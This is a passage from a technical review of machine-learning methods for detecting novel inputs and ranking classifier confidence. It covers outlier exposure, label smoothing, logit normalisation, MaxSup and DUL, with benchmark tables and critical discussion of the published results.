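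On far images for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure was barely better than ordinary confidence, and LogitNorm beat every method in the table that used outliers by at least 7 points. Outliers did help on near images. The choice between LogitNorm and methods that use outliers therefore depends on whether a system is more likely to encounter near or far images.

### Outliers from blended features

Wang and colleagues' BootOOD makes outliers by blending the features of familiar images, so it needs no outside images. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training set. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up equally far from their common centre, with equal angles between them.

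A blend of two class means then lies closer to the centre than either mean does. If each mean is at distance m and the blend contains a share s of the first, its squared distance from the centre is:

m² [1 − 2s(1 − s) · K/(K − 1)]

With ten classes and equal shares, the blend is at two-thirds of the original distance. During training, an extra output layer learns to sort the blended features into a few distance levels, all below the typical distance for familiar images. A second penalty discourages the blends from pointing toward any known class. As with the Objectosphere loss, novel inputs should have shorter features than familiar ones. Wang and colleagues discard the extra layer after training.

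On near images in OpenOOD, BootOOD had an FPR95 of 31.3% for CIFAR-10 with feature length as the detection score, 51.0% for CIFAR-100 with prediction entropy, and 53.0% for ImageNet-200 with ordinary confidence. The choice of score greatly affects the results. Feature length gave an AUROC of 92% for CIFAR-10 but only 43% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the scores using only familiar validation images, but how well a score detects novel images cannot be measured on familiar images alone.

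*BootOOD* also claims that its method beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 83.1%. *AOE* gives plain outlier exposure an AUROC of 88.3% on the same benchmark with the same type of network, and an FPR95 about 20 points lower than BootOOD's. On CIFAR-10, BootOOD also did slightly worse than the LogitNorm network in the table. BootOOD is a reasonable option when no outliers are available, but these results do not show that it can replace training with outliers.

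### Separate subspaces for familiar and novel features

Shen and colleagues dropped targets for outlier predictions altogether. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces of the feature space, one for familiar images and one for outliers. It projects a feature vector onto each subspace and measures the error as the squared length of what is left over. If the subspace is the horizontal axis, the vector (0.6, 0.8) projects to (0.6, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8) and an error of 0.64.

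Training adds three terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first reduces each group's error in its own subspace, the second penalises errors below a chosen margin in the other group's subspace, and the third reduces the overlap between the two subspaces. At test time, the score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the familiar one, so a low score indicates a novel input. Like energy fine-tuning, this method trains a separate detection score and does not directly lower the network's confidence on outliers.

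Compared with plain outlier exposure, RecOE lowered the mean FPR95 from 13.8% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 36.3% on ImageNet. Accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points, and each epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took 18% longer. On ImageNet, training and testing with only the familiar subspace gave an FPR95 of 38.2%, so the outlier subspace accounts for less than two points of the gain.

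RecOE's advantage over outlier exposure was much smaller when the outliers were less varied. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE reduced FPR95 only from 69.2% to 63.6%, and it also reduced AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. RecOE was therefore better than outlier exposure at the usual threshold but worse at ranking familiar and novel images overall.

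## What label smoothing and similar losses cost: findings from 2020 to 2026

Most of the results for label smoothing so far concern accuracy and calibration on familiar inputs, where it often helps. From 2020, researchers also tested how smoothing changes the ranking of inputs by confidence, which determines whether a confidence threshold can catch errors and novel inputs. In most tests smoothing made the ranking worse, and so did several related losses.

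### Weaker detection of novel inputs

Lee and Cheon trained 40-layer Wide ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of smoothing rates (α), and tested how well the networks detected five sets of novel images. Smoothing made detection worse at every α they tried, and larger values made it worse still. For the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks, AUROC dropped steeply once α passed the value that gave the lowest ECE.

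Tuning α on familiar images alone would not reveal the problem, because the α with the lowest ECE also gave higher accuracy than no smoothing on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was lower than without smoothing at α = 0.001 and α = 0.1.

Lee and Cheon argue that smoothing hurts detection because it amounts to outlier exposure on familiar inputs, which brings their confidence closer to that of novel inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and detection would not suffer if smoothing lowered confidence on novel inputs just as much.

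They also tested a second interpretation, that label smoothing is distillation from a teacher that predicts a uniform distribution for every image. If such a teacher makes its students worse at detecting outliers, a teacher that detects them well should make its students better at it. They fine-tuned a teacher with outlier exposure and trained students on its predictions for familiar images only. The teacher detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 84%. A student of the same design reached 91% and a smaller DenseNet reached 93%, although neither student was trained on outliers.

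The students also avoided the teacher's loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had lowered the teacher's accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%, but the student had 76.8% and a lower ECE than the original network. The damage therefore seems to come from giving every familiar image the same uniform component, rather than from soft targets in themselves.

Label smoothing often makes detection worse, but not always. Lee and Cheon tested it on only one architecture. In the experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues described earlier, it also made a Wide ResNet worse at detecting house numbers, but it made a ResNet-110 somewhat better.

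### Errors become harder to spot

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tested whether better calibrated confidence helps detect a network's errors on familiar images. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with mixup, label smoothing, focal loss, an L1 penalty on the logits, and CS-KD, which penalises differences between predictions for examples of the same class. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over three runs.

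| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 90.7% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
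| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 87.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 85.5% |

All five losses lowered AUROC in every row, and also for ConvMixer, a newer design, on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing lowered it by far the most on CIFAR-10. Focal loss usually lowered it by less than a point, and for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 the drop was well within the variation between runs, even though focal loss had reduced that network's ECE from 4.1% to 1.6%. The pattern was similar for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

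At the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 accepted 44.8% of its errors with smoothing and 45.0% without it. But smoothing raised its average risk over all levels of coverage from 1.0% to 2.5%. Because the 95% threshold is lenient, the extra harm must occur at stricter thresholds, among the answers with the highest confidence.

Average risk depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it can fall even when the ranking gets worse. With mixup, the Wide ResNet's average risk on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 5.2% to 5.1%, despite its lower AUROC.

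*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with mixup, label smoothing, focal loss and a logit penalty. AUROC fell in 23 of 24 cases and rose by half a point in the other, focal loss with the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm, the training loss that fixes the length of the logit vector, lowered AUROC in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 1.3 to 8.1 points, so a loss that helps with novel inputs can make ordinary errors harder to find.

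Temperature scaling did less harm than label smoothing. A temperature fitted on held-out images lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points, because scaling can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. Even the best temperature for the test images raised AUROC by less than 0.3 points. A user can also undo temperature scaling, for instance by reporting the scaled confidence while ranking answers by the original one. Label smoothing changes the model's weights, so the original ranking is no longer available.

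### Why better calibration can hide worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues explain the divergence with a standard decomposition of proper scoring rules such as cross-entropy:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss measures how far each confidence level is from the share of answers at that level that are right. The grouping loss arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The irreducible loss comes from labels that even a perfect model could not predict with certainty.

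Suppose again that half of the inputs are easy, with a 99% chance of being answered correctly, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. If we consider only whether each answer is right, a network that is 84.5% confident on every input has a calibration loss of zero and a grouping loss of about 0.10. A network that is 99.9% confident on the easy inputs and 95% confident on the hard ones has a calibration loss of about 0.17 and a grouping loss of zero.

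The overconfident network has the higher total loss, but replacing 99.9% with 99% and 95% with 70% after training corrects its overconfidence. No correction based on confidence alone can remove the other network's grouping loss, and ECE does not measure that loss.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to the loss of information about difficulty that Wang, Feng and Zhang described in 2021. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, smoothing clearly lowered the average confidence of right answers during training and made the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap more.

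### Almost nothing left to answer

These studies used a single smoothing rate, mostly on small images. Xia and colleagues tested different smoothing rates (α) on larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer from scratch on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network must classify every pixel. For each task and network, they varied only α. They avoided mixup and similar techniques, which also change the targets.

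Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered everything. As the threshold rose and coverage fell, the smoothed networks quickly became worse than the unsmoothed ones, and the gap grew with α. When at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, every smoothed ImageNet network had close to zero coverage, which would make it almost useless to a user with that requirement.

In one street scene, segmentation networks trained with and without label smoothing both labelled part of the pavement as road. The network trained without smoothing had fairly low confidence there, but the mistake was among the smoothed network's more confident predictions. A vehicle that slows down or asks for help when confidence is low would have had less warning with the smoothed network.

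The pattern also appeared in smaller tests on film reviews and on two tables of customer data. On the reviews, smoothing reduced errors at full coverage but increased the average risk. The effect on the tables was weaker, even though Xia and colleagues deliberately used a high smoothing rate of 0.6 and little training data. They suggest this is because networks fit such simple data more evenly. The networks also made few errors on the tables, so the measured curves are imprecise.

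Using another score does not avoid the problem. Prediction entropy became worse at finding errors as α increased, much as confidence did. The energy score was much worse than confidence even without smoothing, and smoothing made it worse still.

These results may explain why two earlier surveys of pretrained ImageNet models found accurate networks that were surprisingly poor at selective classification. Many of those networks, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, had used label smoothing. This is only a correlation, because the networks' training also differed in many other ways. One survey also listed label smoothing in the training settings for some of its best Vision Transformers, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this from the original papers or code.

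### Confident errors on sketches

Xia and colleagues expected smoothing to do more harm where a network had learned less about the data. To test this, they mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with, as shifted inputs, 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They accepted the 10% of images (about 9,090) with the highest confidence.

| Network | α | Error rate on accepted photographs | Sketches accepted | Error rate on accepted sketches |
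|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 0 | 1.1% | 559 | 6.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 0.1 | 1.9% | 859 | 11.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 0.2 | 2.5% | 1,161 | 13.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 0.3 | 3.3% | 1,470 | 20.0% |

The smoothed networks accepted more sketches and were wrong about a larger share of them. For the ResNet-50, errors among the accepted answers, which a user would trust most, rose from 168 without smoothing to 470 at the usual rate of α = 0.1 and 905 at α = 0.3.

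The Vision Transformer was harmed less. It was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Zhu and colleagues had proposed flat minima as a remedy and reported that a combination of two such techniques improved calibration and error detection. However, the two networks in the table differ in too many other ways to show whether this technique caused the milder harm.

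### Why training loses the ideal ranking

A network that fit the smoothed labels perfectly would not have this problem, because its confidence would always be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. That confidence would be (1 − α)c + α/K, which rises with c, the true probability that the answer is right. This argument holds only if the network reaches the ideal prediction on every input. Real networks fit some inputs well and others poorly, so Xia and colleagues examined what smoothing does before the fit is perfect.

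Let πₖ be the true probability of class k for an input and pₖ the network's prediction. The derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the logit zₖ are:

- with one-hot targets: pₖ − πₖ
- with label smoothing: pₖ − (1 − α)πₖ − α/K

The difference, απₖ − α/K, is the extra push from smoothing, which lowers the logit when it is positive. For the class that the network has chosen, πₖ is 1 minus the probability of error, P_error, and the push on the top logit is:

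α(1 − P_error) − α/K

The last term is the same for every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The rest is largest when the answer is almost certainly right and smallest when it is probably wrong.

For example, a network trained with ten classes and α = 0.1 might be 90% confident in its answers for two images. If the first answer has a 95% chance of being right and the second only 40%, smoothing pushes down on the top logit with a strength of 0.085 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the push is almost three times as strong on the answer more likely to be right. If training reached a perfect fit, the confidences would settle at 86.5% and 37%, in the right order. If the network never fits the second image well, its answer can keep the higher confidence even though it is probably wrong.

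The push is proportional to α, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm. Xia and colleagues also checked a consequence of their explanation on test images. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed networks' wrong answers tended to have a higher top logit than their right ones, while the unsmoothed networks' top logits were similar for both.

The derivation applies to the training data, and this experimental evidence is the basis for extending it to new images. The derivation also requires training examples that the network gets wrong or fits poorly. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks often make almost no errors on their training sets, so few such examples would remain late in training. Smoothing still reduced AUROC substantially on CIFAR-10, an easy dataset, so the imbalance may arise earlier in training, or other mechanisms may contribute.

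### Logit normalisation after training

The difference in top logits means that a smoothed network still contains information about its errors that its confidence leaves out. Logit normalisation, a method that Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, uses this information without retraining. It keeps the network's answer but replaces the confidence with a new score:

score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ʳ)^(1/r)

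Here z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the mean of all the logits. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for r and kept the value with the lowest average risk on held-out images. For the ResNet-50 with α = 0.2, they kept r = 5.

For example, one image might have logits of 10 and 8 for its two leading classes, and another 13 and 11, with logits of 0 for the other 998 classes in both cases. The gap between the leading classes is 2 for both images, and their confidences are similar, at 85% and 88%. With r = 5, the new scores are 0.94 and 0.93, so the image with the higher top logit now ranks lower. This is the right correction for a smoothed network, because a high top logit at a given confidence is a sign of error there.

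The score reacts this way because it depends on ratios between logits, while the softmax depends on differences. Raising two logits from 10 and 8 to 13 and 11 keeps their difference the same but brings their ratio closer to 1. Xia and colleagues prove that when all logits are positive, adding the same positive constant to each leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the ratio of the largest logit to the length of the logit vector.

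The proof does not apply directly to the formula above, because subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every logit. In practice, the largest few logits vary much more than the rest, as in the example, so the mean changes little. Xia and colleagues found that, among predictions of similar confidence, the score fell as the top logit rose.

Normalisation brought the smoothed networks' risk-coverage curves close to those of the unsmoothed ones, while the smoothed ImageNet networks kept their lower error rate at full coverage. It made little difference to networks trained with plain cross-entropy, because their right and wrong answers of equal confidence have similar top logits. Cattelan and Silva therefore advised using ordinary confidence when normalisation does not help on held-out data.

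Normalisation does not always fix the problem completely. In one street scene, a large area of wrongly classified pixels still ranked high afterwards, in both the smoothed and the unsmoothed network. The score can be used to decide which answers to accept, but it is not a probability, so someone who needs to know the chance of an error has to calibrate it separately.

### Changing the loss instead

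If a positive α pushes good answers down too much, a negative one should do the opposite. *To Smooth or Not?* had recommended negative smoothing for some datasets. With two classes and α = −0.4, the targets are 1.2 for the labelled class and −0.2 for the other, so the loss is −1.2 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p). This loss falls without limit as p approaches 1, so training never reaches a minimum. Xia and colleagues tried to test negative smoothing, but their training runs were too unstable to use.

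Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, proposed a smaller change. Because ln pₖ equals zₖ minus a quantity that is the same for every class, one can write the label smoothing loss as:

−ln p_y + α(z_y − z̄)

Smoothing thus adds a penalty on the labelled class's logit, z_y, even when the network has chosen a different class. MaxSup, short for max suppression, penalises the top logit instead:

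−ln p_y + α(z_max − z̄)

The two losses differ only when the network is wrong. Suppose a network with ten classes gives 90% probability to a wrong class and 5% to the labelled one, and α is 0.1. The table shows the derivative of each loss with respect to those two classes' logits. Training lowers a logit if its derivative is positive and raises it if the derivative is negative.

| Logit | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
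|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong top class | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Labelled class | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.96 |

The table shows that when a network makes an error, training on smoothed targets still lowers the wrong logit and raises the right one, but more weakly than plain cross-entropy does. MaxSup corrects the error slightly more strongly than cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that label smoothing compels a network to reinforce its errors.

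MaxSup's extra push on the top logit is α(1 − 1/K), whether the answer is right or wrong. Xia and colleagues' reasoning implies that this equal treatment should do less damage to the ranking. Confirming that would require risk-coverage curves, but the main evidence for MaxSup concerns accuracy and feature quality.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 77.7% accuracy with MaxSup, 76.9% with label smoothing and 76.4% with cross-entropy. DeiT-Small, a small Vision Transformer, reached 76.5%, 76.1% and 74.4%, respectively. With a shorter training schedule, MaxSup's advantage over label smoothing on the ResNet-50 shrank from 0.8 to 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 2.6% with MaxSup, 3.8% with label smoothing and 10.3% with cross-entropy, but the small difference between MaxSup and label smoothing might disappear after temperature scaling.

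Zhou and colleagues also split the smoothing penalty into two parts, one comparing the labelled class with lower logits and the other comparing it with higher logits. DeiT-Small reached 75.98% accuracy with only the first part and 75.91% with the full penalty, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. With only the second part, its accuracy was 73.6%, below the 74.2% it reached without any penalty. The second part is therefore harmful alone, but the experiment does not show that it lowers accuracy much in ordinary label smoothing, which uses both parts.

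### Transfer to new tasks

Networks pretrained on ImageNet are often reused for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2021 that label smoothing groups each class's features into tighter clusters and makes the features less transferable. This could be because a new task may depend on differences within the old classes, which tighter clusters reduce.

Zhou and colleagues measured the spread of features within each class for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images. The spread was 0.33 with cross-entropy, 0.25 with label smoothing and 0.30 with MaxSup. They then tested transfer with a linear probe, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer on the new dataset. The table shows the accuracy.

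| New dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 70.2% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Food | 72.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Pets | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

Label smoothing lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by more than 5 points on birds and flowers. MaxSup regained some of that accuracy but stayed below cross-entropy on every dataset except pets. On birds, an older variant that adjusts the smoothed targets during training did slightly better than MaxSup.

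The size of the accuracy drop depends on how carefully one tunes the new layer. In an earlier test on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues tried a narrower range of settings for the new layer's weight penalty. Accuracy was 81.4% with cross-entropy, 74.6% with smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. The wider search raised all three figures. It narrowed the gap between cross-entropy and smoothing from 6.8 points to 1.6, but slightly widened the gap between cross-entropy and MaxSup.

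The disadvantage may also disappear when the whole network is fine-tuned. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained DeiT-Small networks to segment scenes in ADE20K, another image collection. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 42.1% after pretraining with cross-entropy, 42.4% with label smoothing and 42.8% with MaxSup. Smoothing is therefore a greater concern in a pretrained network if its features will stay fixed than if further training will change them.

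## What outlier exposure costs: findings from 2022 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that outlier exposure (OE) hardly changed accuracy on familiar images. Later experiments also measured accuracy on shifted images and detection of novel images unlike the auxiliary outliers. Accuracy on familiar images has usually fallen only slightly, but the other two measures can fall substantially.

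### Accuracy on familiar inputs

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they trained an 18-layer ResNet three times with each method. They took the auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR networks from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to avoid overlap with the known classes and the test outliers. In the first version of the benchmark, training and test outliers shared some classes. The new version also has a separate set of outliers for tuning.

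The table shows accuracy on familiar images for ordinary training and for four methods that use auxiliary outliers. MCD trains two output layers to give different predictions for outliers, and UDG sorts unlabelled images into groups to find those that belong to known classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.82% |
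| MixOE | 94.55% | 75.13% | 85.71% |
| MCD | 94.95% | 75.83% | 86.12% |
| UDG | 92.36% | 71.54% | 68.11% |

Outlier exposure lost between 0.4 and 0.6 points. On the two CIFAR datasets, this is comparable to the variation between runs. Some methods that use no outliers lost as much. LogitNorm, for example, lost 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200. Only UDG lost enough on all three datasets to rule it out for most uses.

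Larger losses also occur. In *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara and Aizawa (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then combined copies of its weights saved at different epochs. The standard method learns one coefficient for each copy, and theirs can also separately adjust the strongest component of the last layer's weights. With 300,000 web images as auxiliary outliers, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% for the standard method and from 75.0% to 72.7% for theirs.

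In return, the AUROC of Shinohara and Aizawa's network rose by 2 to 4 points on house numbers, textures and scenes, with ordinary confidence as the score. The standard version gained about 2 points on the first two and lost 1 on scenes. They also fine-tuned a network without combining any weights, and reported 73.94% accuracy both with and without outliers. Such exact agreement is unlikely, so they may have reused one figure.

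### Accuracy on shifted inputs

Most detection tests contain no shifted images, so they cannot show whether a detector wrongly rejects them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore also included full-spectrum detection, a test in which shifted images of known classes count as familiar. These are corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles, and photographs from a newer collection of the same classes.

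For a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, adding the shifted images lowered the AUROC of ordinary confidence from 76.0% to 60.8% on near novel images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most other detectors also lost more than 10 points on near images. They tended to treat an unusual-looking image of a known class as a new class. The researchers did not try outlier exposure on full ImageNet, because they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers. These results therefore show a weakness of detectors in general.

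Outlier exposure could add to the problem because it trains a network to be unsure about a wide range of images. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes the network worse at classifying shifted images. They fine-tuned Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-200, then measured accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise. The table also gives FPR95 on novel images, with familiar inputs as the positives. DUL is the paper's proposed remedy.

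| Familiar data | Auxiliary outliers | Measure | Standard | OE | Energy fine-tuning | DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All of ImageNet | Accuracy with noise | 87.4% | 72.6% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All of ImageNet | FPR95 | 42.0% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | Accuracy with noise | 87.4% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | FPR95 | 42.0% | 11.6% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
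| CIFAR-100 | All of ImageNet | Accuracy with noise | 56.0% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | All of ImageNet | FPR95 | 74.6% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | Accuracy with noise | 56.0% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | FPR95 | 74.6% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 ImageNet classes | Accuracy with noise | 74.8% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
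| ImageNet-200 | 800 ImageNet classes | FPR95 | 58.2% | 53.6% | 59.7% | 49.1% |

Outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR networks' accuracy by between 7 and 15 points on noisy images, but by less than 1 point on clean ones. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed the larger drop.

The largest loss, on CIFAR-10 with all of ImageNet as outliers, may partly come from overlapping classes, since ImageNet contains many pictures of things that CIFAR-10 networks should recognise. The 597-class outlier set excludes these pictures, and the loss with it was less than half as large. On CIFAR-100, however, the two outlier sets caused about equal losses, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

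On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did almost no harm, but it improved FPR95 by less than 5 points. The fine-tuning may have changed this network too little to help or harm it much.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar loss of accuracy with a different network. They trained two 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using the same 597 classes as outliers. The second network's accuracy on shifted images was more than 10% lower. They also reported a significant drop on familiar images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found a drop of only 0.4 points on such images with the same type of network and the same outliers.

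A classifier can lose accuracy under shift without becoming less well calibrated, since ECE stays low if confidence and accuracy fall together. This may be why outlier exposure gave the lowest ECE on corrupted images in Rashid and colleagues' comparison.

### How much weight to give the outliers

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also varied λ, the weight of the outlier loss, on CIFAR-10.

| λ | Error with noise | FPR95 |
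|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

The smallest weight brought most of the improvement in detection. Raising it a thousandfold, to the usual value of 0.5, lowered FPR95 by less than 3 more points but added 5 points of error on noisy images. For energy fine-tuning, a weight of 0.0001 lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without raising the error. Much smaller weights than usual are therefore worth trying for anyone who expects shifted inputs.

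The error rates in this experiment do not match those in the main results, although the settings are supposed to be the same. In the main results, the error on noisy images is 12.7% for the standard network and 27.4% for the network trained with outlier exposure. The trend within the experiment is more reliable than any single figure.

### A lower bound on the loss under shift

Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that the conflict is inherent in any detector that relies on low confidence. Their theorem concerns the average cross-entropy on shifted inputs, which they call the generalisation error. It states that:

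average cross-entropy on shifted inputs ≥ C − average of √(2 KL(u‖p)) over new-class inputs − 2d

Here u is the uniform distribution and p is the network's prediction. Outlier exposure minimises KL(u‖p) plus the constant ln K. As a network's predictions on new classes get closer to uniform, the middle term shrinks and the lower bound on the cross-entropy rises.

The quantity d measures how differently networks can behave on shifted inputs and new-class inputs. It uses the total variation distance between two networks' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. d is the largest value, over all pairs of networks of a given design, of their average distance on shifted inputs minus their average distance on new-class inputs.

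The proof has three steps:

1. A small KL(u‖p) implies a small total variation distance from uniform, so low outlier loss means nearly uniform predictions on new classes.
2. If d is small, predictions on shifted inputs must also be nearly uniform.
3. Nearly uniform predictions are far from the true labels of the shifted inputs, so their cross-entropy is high.

The constant C depends on the labels and the design of the network. If the labels are certain, C is at most 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 with ten classes. Suppose C is 0.8, d is 0.1 and KL(u‖p) is 0.02 on every new-class input. The cross-entropy on shifted inputs must then be at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. If KL(u‖p) is 0.5 instead, the bound is negative and adds no constraint, because cross-entropy is never negative.

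### Whether the theorem's assumption holds

The bound is informative only if d is small. With ten classes, it is never above zero once d reaches 0.4. Zhang, Feng and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that d is limited, because new-class inputs can be anything and some closely resemble familiar or shifted ones.

This argument is weak because d depends on averages over all the inputs, so a few similar ones hardly affect it. For example, one network might classify noisy photographs correctly with full confidence and give uniform predictions on new classes, while a second gives uniform predictions on everything. With ten classes, the distance between their predictions is 0.9 on the noisy photographs and zero on the new classes, so d is at least 0.9 and the bound is −1 or lower. The bound is therefore informative only if the design allows no network that does both jobs well, which is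 close to the conclusion the theorem is meant to support.

The theorem also bounds cross-entropy rather than accuracy, so a network's confidence on shifted images could become very low without the network making more mistakes. For example, if a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 15% and each of the others about 9.4%, its answer is correct, but its cross-entropy is 1.9. The measured drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence of a conflict than the theorem is.

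Energy fine-tuning does not explicitly target uniform predictions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that training tends to produce them anyway. To raise an outlier's energy, each step lowers every logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first logit falls 18 times as much as either of the others, which evens out the logits. This is consistent with the table, where energy fine-tuning also lost accuracy on noisy images, though usually less than outlier exposure did.

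### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

The remedy in *The Best of Both Worlds* is decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), which marks outliers as unfamiliar without changing the class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the prediction:

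pₖ = αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ

For a given prediction, a larger sum means that the distribution is more concentrated around it. With three classes, outputs of 80, 10 and 10 and outputs of 8, 1 and 1 both give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second distribution is much more spread out. This spread is the distributional uncertainty, h. Training can therefore raise h on an outlier from low to high while leaving the confidence at 80%.

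DUL starts from a trained network and minimises:

average cross-entropy on familiar examples + average over outliers of [λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p‖p₀)]

Here h₀ and p₀ are the distributional uncertainty and the prediction before fine-tuning. The first outlier term penalises the network until h exceeds h₀ by a margin m, and the second keeps the class probabilities close to p₀. At test time, a high h marks an input as novel.

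DUL matched or slightly exceeded the standard network's accuracy on noisy images in all five settings, and its accuracy on clean images stayed within about half a point of the standard network's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on noisy images varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the small apparent gains there are weak evidence of improvement. DUL also had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure in every setting. The conflict thus seems to come from the uniform target, since training on outliers without it did not cause the same damage.

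Another experiment supports this. When the researchers added the second outlier term to ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy images recovered from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. The added term counteracts the drop in confidence that outlier exposure relies on. With energy fine-tuning, adding the term raised accuracy on noisy images from 79.0% to 87.5%, and FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%.

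Like energy fine-tuning, DUL does not require low confidence on outliers. If the network was 99% confident that a house number was a truck, it should stay about that confident, and only the second score shows that the image is an outlier.

### Test outliers unlike the training outliers

OpenOOD's near and far groups give some idea of how well detection carries over to other kinds of novel image. For the CIFAR networks, the images are grouped by content, with images of objects in the near group. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide the images this way, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for detectors.

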